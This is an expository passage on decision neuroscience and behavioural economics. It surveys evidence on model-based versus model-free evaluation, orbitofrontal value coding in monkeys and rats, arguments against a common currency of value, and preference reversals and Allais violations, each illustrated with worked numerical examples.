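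Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) make the most important criticism of the idea that people mix model-based and model-free choice, in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*. They found that people given more detailed instructions made mostly model-based choices, with little or no simple model-free influence. An earlier poster on the project, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (2018), describes two versions of the task, one about magic carpets with 21 participants and one about spaceships with 24. Both used a story to explain why people sometimes ended up in the unusual place.

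Hare and Feher da Silva argue that people who misunderstand the task can appear to rely on stored values. Suppose the left symbol takes Ann to blue, and she wrongly concludes that the symbols have swapped and left now usually leads to blue. She looks ahead, gives left a value of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57, and chooses it again. Model-free evaluation would predict the same choice, even though she made it by consulting a model.

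This criticism supports the argument from the world model, since it suggests that people consult models more often than originally estimated. But Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Dayan pointed out in 2015 that choices based on stored values can also look like planning. Someone could learn the rule "after winning on blue, choose right" by storing a separate value for each symbol after each kind of win. She would then switch to right just as a planner would, without looking ahead. The two-step task therefore can't establish by itself that people use a model. Sensory preconditioning is stronger evidence, because the animal has had no chance to store a value by being rewarded after A.

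### How reliably the task measures a person

So far, there is only weak evidence that w is a lasting feature of a person, like height. If it were, researchers could use it to tell who relies on a model and who doesn't. That would also support the sixth premise, that science could measure how people evaluate.

The estimate depends on what the task rewards. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) notes that the original version gave people little incentive to use a model, and that a newer version rewards it more. A low weight in the original might mean only that planning wasn't worth the effort. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, tested whether people can learn to adapt their strategy to their environment, and conclude that its demands do guide which kind of control people use. If so, w depends partly on the person's situation.

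*Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task* (2019) proposes improving the measurement by using people's reaction times as well as their choices. In a study of people with alcohol use disorder, *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025), the average weight was 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.22. To check their method, the researchers simulated people with known weights and estimated those weights from the simulated choices. The true and estimated weights had a correlation of 0.82. The method therefore works well if people choose in the way the model assumes, but this check doesn't show that a real person would get a similar score if tested again a month later.

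Retests of related tasks give reason for caution, because people's scores can be inconsistent. In *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* (2025), people played several gambling games twice, six weeks apart. Measures of how they explored their options had reliabilities of about 0.1 to 0.5, where 1 is perfect consistency. Measures of Pavlovian evaluation have similar problems. In one common task, people must press a button for some symbols and hold back for others, and the prospect of a reward makes it harder to hold back. *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* (2025) finds that this bias shrank when people repeated the task a few days later, and that estimates for individuals were unreliable.

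These are different tasks, so the numbers don't apply directly to w. Low reliability could also arise because the measurement is noisy or because people really evaluate differently from one occasion to the next. Only the second would be evidence against stable evaluation, and a pair of scores from the same person isn't enough to distinguish between them.

### When the evaluations disagree

These experiments are good evidence for the modest conclusion that rats and people can predict an outcome, value it according to how they feel about it now, and change what they do before they have any new experience of the action. However, the outcomes were food, smells, shocks and small sums of money, all of which the subjects expected to experience themselves. The experiments are not evidence that anyone uses the same process to evaluate distant states of the world, such as whether a friend on another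 planet is alive.

They also create a difficulty for the strong conclusion, because a brain can contain more than one evaluation of the same action. On the morning after the poisoning, pressing the lever has a model-based value of −8 and a stored value of 8. If the rat combined them with a weight of 0.39, the median from the two-step task, pressing would be worth 0.39 × (−8) + 0.61 × 8 = 1.76, and it would press. A second rat might expect the same results from pressing and find cheese just as disgusting, but have a stored value of only 2 because it has pressed the lever less often. For this rat, pressing would be worth 0.39 × (−8) + 0.61 × 2 = −1.9, so it would leave the lever alone. Both rats expect the same outcomes and find them equally good or bad, so a utility function over those outcomes can't explain why they choose differently.

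A defender could reply that a stored value is just an old estimate of the same utility. The first rat's 8 was correct when cheese was worth 10, and eating enough poisoned cheese would correct it. The rat might even correct it without eating any more cheese. Daw and colleagues scanned their participants' brains and looked at the ventral striatum, a deep area that researchers had linked to model-free prediction errors. The signal there reflected both model-free and model-based evaluation, in about the proportions that explained people's choices. They suggest that a model might help to train stored values. If so, a rat could bring its stored value down from 8 to below zero by imagining six times that it pressed the lever and ate the cheese.

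This reply works fairly well for stored values, because they come from rewards the animal has received. It doesn't work for Hershberger's chicks. Chasing the cup had never brought them food, so their approach can't have been based on an out-of-date estimate of the reward. Some people respond that only the model-based system holds a person's true utility function. They would then need a reason to set aside the other evaluations, which also affect what people do.

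## Evidence that the brain represents values, and the case against it

One way to find out which of these evaluations is a person's utility function, if any of them is, would be to look for it in her brain. Suppose a scientist finds that some of a woman's neurons fire faster when she looks at an orange than when she looks at an apple, and that she prefers oranges. The neurons might just be responding to the colour. To count as a measurement of value, their activity would have to pass three tests:

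- Varying with value: the activity follows how much she wants something, whatever it is, and not just its size, colour or flavour.
- Keeping its meaning: if a certain rate of firing stands for the value of an orange when the alternative is an apple, it stands for the same value when the alternative is a pear.
- Use in choosing: her choices depend on the activity, so if the scientist alters it, her choices change to match.

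The modest conclusion could be true even if the meaning of the activity changed with the options available, since a brain might evaluate each option afresh against the others. On the mechanistic reading, the strong conclusion requires that meaning to stay the same. It also requires a common currency, a single scale on which the brain compares unlike goods such as oranges, money and free time.

### Monkeys choosing between juices

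The best-known evidence comes from Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, which recorded from 931 neurons while monkeys chose between two juices. On each trial, symbols on the left and right of a screen showed a monkey which juices it could have and how many drops of each. After a delay of one or two seconds, the monkey looked towards the offer it wanted and received that juice.

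Monkeys can't report how much they like a juice, so the experimenters inferred this from their choices. In one session, a monkey chose between water and Kool-Aid. It preferred one drop of water to one of Kool-Aid. When offered one drop of water or four of Kool-Aid, it took each about equally often, and with larger amounts of Kool-Aid it usually took the Kool-Aid. A curve through all the choices put the point of indifference at 4.1 drops, so a drop of water was worth 4.1 drops of Kool-Aid if value is proportional to quantity. Padoa Schioppa (2010), in *Choices, Values and Neurons*, a lecture on this research, points out that such exchange rates vary with the monkey, the juices and the session.

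With this exchange rate, we can express every offer in drops of Kool-Aid:

| Offer | Value of the water | Value of the Kool-Aid | Likely choice | Value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 water or 3 Kool-Aid | 4.1 | 3 | Water | 4.1 |
| 1 water or 6 Kool-Aid | 4.1 | 6 | Kool-Aid | 6 |
| 2 water or 6 Kool-Aid | 8.2 | 6 | Water | 8.2 |

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three kinds of neuron, which correspond to columns of this table. Offer value cells follow the value of one of the juices, whether or not the monkey chooses it. Chosen value cells follow the value of whichever juice the monkey chooses, shown in the last column. Taste cells fire at one rate when the monkey chooses water and at another when it chooses Kool-Aid, however much it gets. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) reports that these three variables explained the neurons'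 activity better than many others, including the total of the two values and the difference between them.

The chosen value cells look most like a common currency. They should fire at about the same rate for one drop of water as for four drops of Kool-Aid, despite the difference in flavour and volume. Their activity also did not depend on whether a juice was on the left or the right.

Other experiments have extended the result to more kinds of good. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe neurons whose activity combined the amount of juice with how long the monkey had to wait or how hard it had to work for it. In another experiment, male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and the activity of neurons varied with the combined value of the juice and the picture. Wolfram Schultz's *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons*, a summary of his group's work, describes monkeys choosing between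 bundles of two juices. Bundles that a monkey liked equally produced similar neural responses. As it drank more of a bundle of blackcurrant and grape juice, the grape juice lost value relative to the blackcurrant, and the responses changed accordingly. This is good evidence that the activity varies with value, because the juices had not changed.

### When the alternatives change

A Harvard Gazette article, *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007), illustrates the second test with a diner who prefers lobster to steak and steak to salmon. A neuron that represents the value of steak should respond to steak the same way whether the alternative is salmon or lobster. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, tested this by having monkeys choose between two of three juices at a time. A neuron's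 response to a juice typically did not depend on which other juice was available, a property they call menu invariance.

Menu invariance matters because it is connected to transitivity. If the value of each option doesn't depend on the alternative, an animal that chooses by comparing values will never choose in a cycle, except by mistake. But this doesn't tell us what happens in the brains of people who do violate transitivity. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai note that experimenters can design choices in which people systematically violate it, and they suggest using such choices to look for the limits of menu invariance.

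Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz had reported an apparently contrary result in 1999. They found neurons that responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai attribute this to range adaptation, in which a neuron spreads its limited range of firing rates over the values currently available. According to *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, the firing rate of an offer value cell is a linear function of value, and its slope is inversely proportional to the range of values. In the simplest case, where values start at zero, we can write this as

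r = r₀ + (R / ΔV) × V

where V is the value of the offer, ΔV is the range of values, r₀ is the firing rate for an offer worth nothing, and R is the span of firing rates that the neuron can cover. Suppose r₀ is 0 and R is 20 spikes a second. If apple juice offers range in value from 0 to 5, an offer worth 4 produces 16 spikes a second. If they range from 0 to 10, the same offer produces only 8.

A brain that only compared firing rates would then make mistakes. Suppose apple juice offers range in value from 0 to 5 and grape juice offers from 0 to 10. A grape juice offer worth 6 produces 12 spikes a second, while an apple juice offer worth 4 produces 16, so the brain would choose the apple juice. Monkeys don't seem to make this mistake. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range of values did not change their preferences, which implies that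 the decision circuit corrects for the adaptation. Rescaling the values of both juices by the same factor would be harmless, since utilities are unique only up to scale and zero point, but rescaling only one juice's values could change which juice the brain chooses.

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai give a reason to think these neurons represent a quantity and not just which juice is better. An offer value cell covered the same span of firing rates whether or not its juice was the preferred one. Adaptation is also fairly slow, taking at least 10 to 20 trials to complete, so a neuron can respond consistently from one trial to the next and still adjust when a change in the range lasts longer.

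Divisive normalisation is a faster kind of adjustment, which neuroscientists first used to describe the visual cortex. It divides the response to each option by the total value of all the options:

Rᵢ = K Vᵢ / (σ + Σ Vⱼ)

Here Rᵢ is the response to option i, Vᵢ is its value, the sum is over all the options, and K and σ are constants. Suppose K is 100, σ is 10, and there are two options worth 20 and 10. The responses are 100 × 20 / 40 = 50 and 100 × 10 / 40 = 25. If a third option worth 40 appears, the responses to the first two fall to 25 and 12.5. Their order stays the same, but the gap between them halves. If firing rates vary randomly by as much as before, the brain will choose the worse of the two more often, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the person's preferences had changed.

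Under divisive normalisation, the response to an option depends on the alternatives, which violates strict menu invariance. But an observer who knew K and σ could calculate the original values from the responses to all the options. So activity that changes with the alternatives doesn't by itself show that the brain lacks a fixed scale of value.

What a neuron represents can also change. Xie and Padoa-Schioppa (2016), in *Neuronal Remapping and Circuit Persistence in Economic Decisions*, found that neurons associated with one juice became associated with a different one when the set of juices changed, although neurons that worked together continued to do so. *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* reports that when some offers required more effort, some neurons followed the value of a particular juice and others followed the value of the easier or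 harder option, whichever juice it was. A scientist who found a woman's "apple juice neurons" on Monday could not assume that their activity would still reflect her liking for apple juice on Friday, and would have to compare it with her choices again.

### Scans and brain injuries in people

Most evidence about people comes from brain scans, which measure changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* reports that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex, tracks how much people will pay for foods in an auction. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai list scanning studies in which people weighed money against food, delay or risk, and others in which the outcomes included electric shocks. All of them found activity related to value in the medial or central part of the orbitofrontal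 cortex. These signals are often closer to the midline in people than in monkeys, and nobody knows why. Barack (2025) notes in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* that researchers have also recorded electrical activity directly in people and found a similar range of variables.

In one of the scanning studies, people made imaginary moral choices involving the number of lives at risk and the chance that a rescue would succeed. This goes beyond the experiments with levers and snacks because the participants would not experience the deaths themselves. It is some evidence that brains evaluate such outcomes in much the same way as food and money, though people might not value real lives as they valued imaginary ones.

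Brain scans show that activity correlates with value, but not that the brain needs this activity to choose. Injuries provide better evidence that it does. *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) reviews studies of people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. One such patient, EVR, could spend hours deciding where to eat. He compared the restaurants' seating plans, menus and management, drove to each one to see how busy it was, and still couldn't choose.

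In groups of patients, the effects are smaller. Some studies found that patients chose in cycles more often than healthy people, but others did not. When patients make the same choices repeatedly, their preferences vary more than other people's but are basically transitive. Extra variation alone can produce cycles. Suppose someone ranks three foods A, B and C in that order and chooses the higher-ranked food in any pair 95% of the time. If she makes each of the three choices once, she will choose in a cycle about 5% of the time. If she chooses the higher-ranked food only 70% of the time, this rises to 21%, although her ranking is the same.

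Padoa-Schioppa and Cai concluded from the patients who chose in cycles that damage to the orbitofrontal cortex disrupts the ability to compute or compare values. The later evidence supports a weaker claim. Messimeris and colleagues suggest that the region makes valuation more consistent and that other areas can partly compensate when it is damaged.

### Changing the activity

Experimenters can test whether the brain uses these signals by altering them and seeing whether choices change. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) describe two experiments in which they passed electric currents through the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between juices. In the earlier one, currents of 25 to 125 microamps biased the monkeys' choices, and part of the bias depended on the range of values.

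Range adaptation could explain this. In the juice example, a unit of value adds 4 spikes a second for apple juice, which has the narrower range, and 2 for grape juice. If a current adds 4 spikes a second to the response to each offer, then once the brain corrects for the ranges, the value of the apple juice rises by one unit and that of the grape juice by two, so the monkey should choose grape juice more often. This is strong evidence that the brain uses the signals, because the size of each change follows from what the firing rates represent.

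In the later experiment, Ballesta and colleagues used currents of only 5 to 15 microamps, which were too weak to bias the values. The two offers appeared one after the other, so the monkeys could compare them only when they saw the second. In 42 sessions, the experimenters applied the current during the second offer. The exchange rate between the juices stayed about the same, but the monkeys chose less consistently. For example, a monkey that would have taken six drops of Kool-Aid over one of water 95% of the time might now do so only 85%. In another 49 sessions, the experimenters applied the current during the first offer, and the monkeys' choices did not become less consistent.

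The weak current didn't slow the monkeys down, make them fail more trials, or make them more likely to repeat their last choice. The region therefore seems to contribute to comparing values. But a current excites many kinds of neuron near the electrode, so the experiment can't show which kinds compare the values.

Experiments in which researchers switched the region off are harder to interpret. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, trained six rats to choose between food pellets with flavours such as banana, bacon and chocolate. They used a virus to make neurons in the medial orbitofrontal cortex sensitive to light, so a laser could silence them on half the trials. The average exchange rate between the flavours was about 1.65 to 1 whether the laser was on or off, and the rats chose no less consistently when it was on.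 A change of about a tenth in the exchange rate would have been statistically significant. The laser did disrupt how the same rats worked for food in another task, so the method was effective. The group had already silenced the lateral part of the region, which had no effect on these choices either.

Gore, Hernandez and colleagues found the opposite in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023). Their rats chose between blackcurrant-flavoured and lemon-flavoured water. When the researchers silenced the ventrolateral orbitofrontal cortex in 12 of them, the rats chose the larger reward less often, and their preferences between the flavours no longer matched those they showed on other trials. When only one reward was available, the rats still responded faster to a cue for a larger reward. They apparently still knew what the cues were worth but had trouble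 using that knowledge to choose.

Differences between species may explain why the results from rodents don't match those from monkeys. Gore and colleagues found that activity in rats mostly reflected how much reward was on each side and which side the rat chose, whereas location made little difference in monkeys. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai add that quantity and delay affect different neurons in rodents, and that the region may not correspond closely to the one with the same name in primates. But species differences can't explain why two groups working with rats disagreed. The groups silenced somewhat different parts of the region, although the lateral and ventrolateral parts are close together.

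Whether rats need the region may also depend on the task. In later experiments by Gardner's group, which Zhou and colleagues review, silencing the region left practised choices unchanged but stopped rats from adjusting them after a meal of one kind of pellet. Perhaps a rat needs the region to recalculate a value and can otherwise rely on what it has learned. This explanation fits the earlier results from Gardner and colleagues better than those from Gore and colleagues, whose rats were also well trained.

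Gardner and colleagues suggest that several circuits support choice in parallel, so others can take over when one is silent. This could also explain why a weak current disrupted choices in monkeys. The rest of the brain may continue to rely on a region that is active but noisy, while the animal may use another method if the region is silent. Ballesta and colleagues report that silencing the region in mice led to simple habits, such as repeating the last choice or licking on one side.

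### Hayden and Niv's case against common currency

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) argue that the brain does not normally represent value on a common scale or use it to choose. Hayden had earlier helped prove that a chooser who never calculates values can make the same choices between simple gambles as one who does. He and Niv accept that the brain can calculate values when it needs to, but think it rarely does. For example, someone choosing between an orange and a car doesn't have to work out what each is worth. She can take the orange if she is thirsty or the car if she has to get somewhere.

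Hayden and Niv first question what the recordings mean. A valuable option attracts attention, causes excitement and leads to more vigorous movements, so neurons involved in any of these will seem to follow value. Experimenters infer value from choices, so neurons involved in anything else that influences choices will seem to follow value too. The activity of many neurons also depends on the alternatives. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (2019), Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues showed monkeys two options in turn and found that, when the second appeared, many neurons encoded the difference in value between them. Hayden and Niv point out that a difference is the result of a comparison, so the values being compared must come from somewhere else, if they exist at all.

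Some neurons in the region fire faster as value rises, others fire more slowly, and most show no relationship with value. Hayden and Niv suggest that the neurons could represent which option is present rather than its value. Suppose a neuron has an arbitrary response to each of three juices. Its responses can fall in six possible orders, and two of these match the animal's preferences, either from best to worst or from worst to best. So about a third of such neurons would appear to encode value by chance.

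Hayden and Niv also describe ways to choose without calculating values. One is the priority heuristic, which Eduard Brandstätter and his colleagues proposed in 2006. For gambles that offer only gains, it works as follows:

1. Compare the smallest amounts each gamble could pay. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, take the gamble with the better minimum.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the minimum. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the smaller chance of it.
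3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the largest prize.

Suppose gamble P offers a 32% chance of $100, Q a 26% chance of $120, and R a 20% chance of $150. Each pays nothing otherwise, so all three have the same minimum. P and Q differ by only 6 percentage points in the chance of winning nothing, so a person who uses the heuristic takes Q for its larger prize. For the same reason, she takes R over Q. But P and R differ by 12 points, so she takes P over R for its better chance of winning. Her choices form a cycle, and she never works out what any of the gambles is worth.

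According to decision by sampling, another theory of this kind, people judge an amount by comparing it with a few others that come to mind. If someone who gets a £50 bonus thinks of £5, £10, £20 and £100, the bonus is larger than three of the four and seems good. If she thinks of £40, £60, £80 and £200, it is larger than only one and seems poor. The comparisons produce a score, but it depends on what she happens to remember.

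People and animals may also learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. In a machine learning design called the actor-critic, the critic learns to predict the reward in a situation. The actor becomes more likely to repeat an action that brings more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely to repeat one that brings less. Hayden and Niv give the example of four actions that bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After enough practice, the actor may give the third action a strength of 1 and the others 0, so that it always chooses the third. A scientist who read these strengths as values would think that the third action was much better than the fourth, although both bring 3 drops.

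An experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues suggests that people sometimes learn this way. Participants learned which of two options was more likely to win money, and which of two others was less likely to lose it. Later they chose between the worse of the two winning options and the better of the two losing ones. They tended to choose the losing option, which had been the right choice in its original pair. Someone who had learned how much each option paid would have chosen the winning one.

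### Replies to the case

Attention and excitement can't easily explain the activity of the offer value cells. When a monkey can have one drop of water or three drops of Kool-Aid, it usually takes the water, but the activity of some of these cells still varies with the amount of Kool-Aid. Excitement about the coming drink should vary with the value of the water instead. Movement plans are even less likely to explain the activity, since it does not depend on where the juice is. Attention and excitement could more easily explain the chosen value cells, because a monkey may well get more excited about a better drink.

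The suggestion that neurons represent identity is weaker when many amounts are on offer. With five amounts of a single juice, there are 120 possible orders of response and only two run steadily up or down, so neurons would rarely follow the amount by chance. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, which to their knowledge nobody had carried out. If neurons represent value on a common scale, their response to a new combination of two symbols that each promise 0.1 ml of juice should resemble their response to a single symbol that promises 0.2 ml. Schultz's bundles come close to this test, since they combine two juices and the responses match the monkey's preferences, but neurons that reflected only preference would respond the same way.

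A harder objection to answer is that if experimenters can measure value only through preference, they can't show that a neuron represents value and not just preference, because they can't find cases in which the two differ. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* partly answers this. When juices appeared one after the other instead of together, monkeys were biased toward the second offer and toward the juice they generally preferred. These biases led them to choose offers that were less valuable, judging by the activity of their neurons. So the neuronal measure of value can conflict with a choice. But it isn't fully independent of choice, because researchers in this line of work use choices to interpret the neurons, as *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* explains.

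The theories of choice without value also have gaps. The priority heuristic applies to gambles, whose amounts and probabilities have an obvious order, but flavours have no such order. Learned actions can't explain why a rat stops pressing a lever for food that has made it sick, even before it has had a chance to learn that pressing is no longer a good idea. The actor-critic doesn't avoid values entirely, because the critic has to put juice, effort and everything else that matters on one scale to tell whether an action went better than expected. Hayden and Niv accept that this kind of learning assumes a common currency for rewards, but reply that the currency need not be consistent or transitive. Their reply challenges the strong conclusion, which depends on consistency, but leaves the modest one intact.

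### Values or a map of the task

The orbitofrontal cortex might represent the situation an animal is in and what could happen next, rather than values. Barack compares this newer theory, called task state theory, with the older one. In one of his examples, a pedestrian stands on the south side of a street. If she crosses now, she has a 60% chance of reaching the north side and a 40% chance of ending up in hospital. If she waits, she stays where she is. According to task state theory, the orbitofrontal cortex represents these situations and the links between them.

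The theory explains some results that are hard to reconcile with the value theory. Monkeys with damage to the region can learn as well as other monkeys which objects bring food, which is surprising if the region stores the values of the objects. But after they eat their fill of one food, they keep choosing the object that brings it. This makes sense if the region keeps track of how the situation has changed. Neurons there also respond to the rule that currently applies in a task.

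Task state theory has difficulties too. In one experiment, monkeys had to choose the same kind of picture four times in a row before switching to another kind, with no cues to show where they were in the sequence. Monkeys with extensive damage to the region did this as well as healthy ones. Other areas, including the hippocampus, also seem to represent the state of a task.

Barack argues that researchers emphasise different findings because they start with different hypotheses about what the region computes. Some researchers have proposed a compromise, in which the region sets or updates the values of task states. This is close to the fourth premise of the argument from the world model, that the brain evaluates the states it predicts. If the compromise is right, evaluation and modelling may take place in the same tissue, so researchers could not separate them by location alone.

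Value signals also appear in many other parts of the brain, including the ventral striatum, areas that control movement and even the visual cortex (Stott and Redish, 2015, *Representations of Value in the Brain*). Some of these signals may only strengthen other activity, such as the response to the sight of something desirable. Others may belong to separate systems that evaluate options in different ways. In both monkeys and rats, value signals appeared in the ventral striatum before they appeared in the frontal areas, so the orbitofrontal cortex may not be where the brain first works out what an option is worth. *Neuronal activity in the gustatory cortex during economic choice* reports that neurons in the part of the cortex that processes taste, another obvious candidate, don't systematically represent the values of individual offers.

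Stott and Redish point out that if these signals can rank options differently, the brain must have some way to settle the conflict. They ask whether such conflicts could explain why people's choices depend on how the options are described. If so, a new description could change a person's choice by giving one signal more influence, even if each signal's ranking stayed the same.

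## Whether evaluations depend on how a choice is presented

Psychologists and economists can test the effect of a description without looking inside the brain. They present the same options in two ways and compare what people choose. If a person's utility function is stable across presentations, her ranking of the options should stay the same. But people also make mistakes, so much of the dispute is about whether a change in their answers reflects their preferences or just noise.

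In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's version of the survivors and deaths problem, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the first programme, but most choose the gamble when the experimenters describe the same programmes by the number of deaths. The descriptions aren't quite equivalent, because "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and a reader might think that some of them could survive too. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions in Gains and Losses*, attribute part of the effect to this mismatch. When DeKay repeated the experiment in 2026 with 1,697 people, the wording still affected the choices of the 477 who saw complete descriptions of the options.

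### Choosing a bet and pricing it

People may also rank two bets differently depending on whether they choose between them or put a price on each. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of bets such as this one:

| Bet | Could win | Could lose | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | $4 (99% chance) | $1 (1% chance) | $3.95 |
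| $ bet | $16 (33% chance) | $2 (67% chance) | $3.94 |

The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Someone with a utility function should ask more for the bet she prefers, because her price is the amount of money she finds exactly as good as the bet. The students chose the P bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they asked more for the $ bet. When they had chosen the $ bet, they asked more for the P bet in only 6% of cases.

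Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting down, often not far enough. Someone who adjusts 70% of the way from the prize to the average payoff will price the $ bet at about $7.56 and the P bet at about $3.97. When she chooses between the bets, she has no such starting point, so the prize matters less.

A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this explanation. The larger the possible loss on the $ bet compared with the P bet, the more people chose the P bet (a correlation of 0.82), but the losses had no such effect on prices. The ratio of the two prizes was correlated with which bet people priced higher (0.55) but not with which they chose (−0.03). This time the participants named the most they would pay to play each bet, which reduced the overpricing and made reversals less common. Even so, 46 of the 66 participants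 reversed more often in the predicted direction than in the other.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the reversals. In a third experiment, 14 men played the bets for money. They made each choice and named each price three times, and before the third time the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider. When they had chosen the P bet, they still asked more for the $ bet 56% of the time, compared with 11% for the opposite reversal. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

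The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit the psychologists' findings as applied to economics, but they found the reversals too. When people chose the P bet, they reversed 56% of the time when nothing depended on their answers and 70% of the time when real money did. Real money didn't eliminate reversals, but later theorists have questioned whether it made them more common, since the answer depends on how one measures them.

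### Whether noise could produce the reversals

Noise can make people's choices conflict with their prices even if their preferences don't change. Suppose a woman slightly prefers the P bet. She chooses it nine times out of ten, but she finds prices harder to judge, so she prices it higher than the other bet only six times out of ten. In a large group of people like her, 90% would choose the P bet and 60% would price it higher.

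In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) worked out which combinations of choices and prices are compatible with stable preferences. Their basic assumption is that each person is more likely than not to favour the same bet whether choosing or pricing. They also considered stronger assumptions, then collected 323 earlier experiments comparing choices with valuations. In most of them, people favoured the safer option more often when choosing than when pricing. But even under the strongest assumptions, only 45% of the experiments fell outside the range that stable preferences allow, and 20% did so by a statistically significant margin.

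The basic rule is lenient, but it is still hard to reconcile with Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment. The students priced the P bet higher in only 11.6% of cases. Under the rule, students who really preferred the P bet would have priced it higher at least half the time, so they can have preferred it in at most 23.2% of cases. But they chose it in 51%. Even if they always chose the P bet when they preferred it, they must have chosen it at least 36% of the time when they didn't. People who go against their preferences that often should feel nearly indifferent. Yet when students chose the P bet and later priced the $ bet higher, they rated the strength of their preference at 3.1 on average, where 1 was slight and 4 was very strong.

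O'Donoghue and colleagues also had a second collection of 424 experiments in which the same people both made choices and stated valuations. This allows a much more powerful test, because a person's valuation predicts how likely she is to choose each option. They divided these data into 84 groups and rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of them. But people were more cautious when choosing in only about half the groups, and more cautious when stating a valuation in the rest. Choosing tended to make people more cautious when they compared a certain amount with a gamble that had two outcomes, but less cautious when the gamble had three.

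The test assumes that preferences and noise are normally distributed and independent of each other. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that a rejection might mean only that these assumptions are wrong. If the assumptions are roughly right, the method of asking affects people's apparent preferences, but not in the single direction that earlier researchers described.

### The Allais choices

People's choices between gambles can also conflict with each other. The French economist Maurice Allais published the classic example in 1953. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, used a version with small sums in Swiss francs:

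- Choice 1: 17 francs for certain, or a gamble with a 15% chance of 23 francs, an 80% chance of 17 francs and a 5% chance of nothing.
- Choice 2: a 20% chance of 17 francs, or a 15% chance of 23 francs.

Many people take the certain 17 francs in choice 1 and the chance of 23 francs in choice 2. Suppose someone like this maximises expected utility, and set the utility of getting nothing to 0. Her first choice means that

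u(17) > 0.15u(23) + 0.8u(17)

Subtracting 0.8u(17) from both sides gives 0.2u(17) > 0.15u(23). But her second choice means that 0.15u(23) > 0.2u(17). No values of u(17) and u(23) can satisfy both inequalities. She has violated the independence axiom, because the two choices differ only in the 80% of cases that her decision doesn't affect, where she gets 17 francs in choice 1 and nothing in choice 2.

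In a simpler version, a person chooses between 16 francs for certain and an 80% chance of 21 francs, then chooses again with both chances of winning divided by four. If she takes the 16 francs but then prefers a 20% chance of 21 francs to a 25% chance of 16, she contradicts herself in the same way. Her first choice requires u(16) > 0.8u(21), while her second requires 0.25u(16) < 0.2u(21), which is the same as u(16) < 0.8u(21).

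Noise can produce this pattern too, as McGranaghan and colleagues argued in 2024. Suppose a woman's utilities are 1 for 21 francs and 0.85 for 16. She prefers the safer option both times, by 0.05 when it is certain but by only 0.0125 when the chances are a quarter as large. If normally distributed noise makes her choose the riskier option 20% of the time in the first case, the same noise makes her choose it about 42% of the time in the second. She will show the Allais pattern on about 33% of occasions and the opposite pattern on about 12%, even though her utility function stays the same. When McGranaghan and colleagues asked people for valuations instead of choices, they found little evidence of a systematic preference for the Allais pattern.

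Alós-Ferrer and colleagues agree that noise could explain the earlier results, so they tried to separate it from preference. They had 115 students make each of 18 choices 11 times, and they timed every response. In a typical Allais choice, students often changed their minds. They chose the same option all 11 times in only 42% of cases. But people generally decide faster when they have a stronger preference, so the times carry extra information. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that a student really prefers x to y if, for every time t,

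pₓFₓ(t) ≥ pᵧFᵧ(t)

and the inequality is strict for at least one t. Here pₓ is the share of the repetitions in which he chose x, and Fₓ(t) is the proportion of those choices that took him no longer than t. In other words, wherever we stop the clock, he has chosen x at least as often as y. If his quickest choices were all for y but he chose x more often overall, the test reaches no conclusion.

The test identified a preference in about 89% of cases. In three sets of the simpler choices, 9% to 14% of students really preferred the risky option when the alternative was certain, but 52% to 65% did when the experimenters scaled down the chances. For the choices with a shared 80% chance, the proportion rose from 37% to 52% in one set and from 34% to 53% in another, but there was no significant difference in a third.

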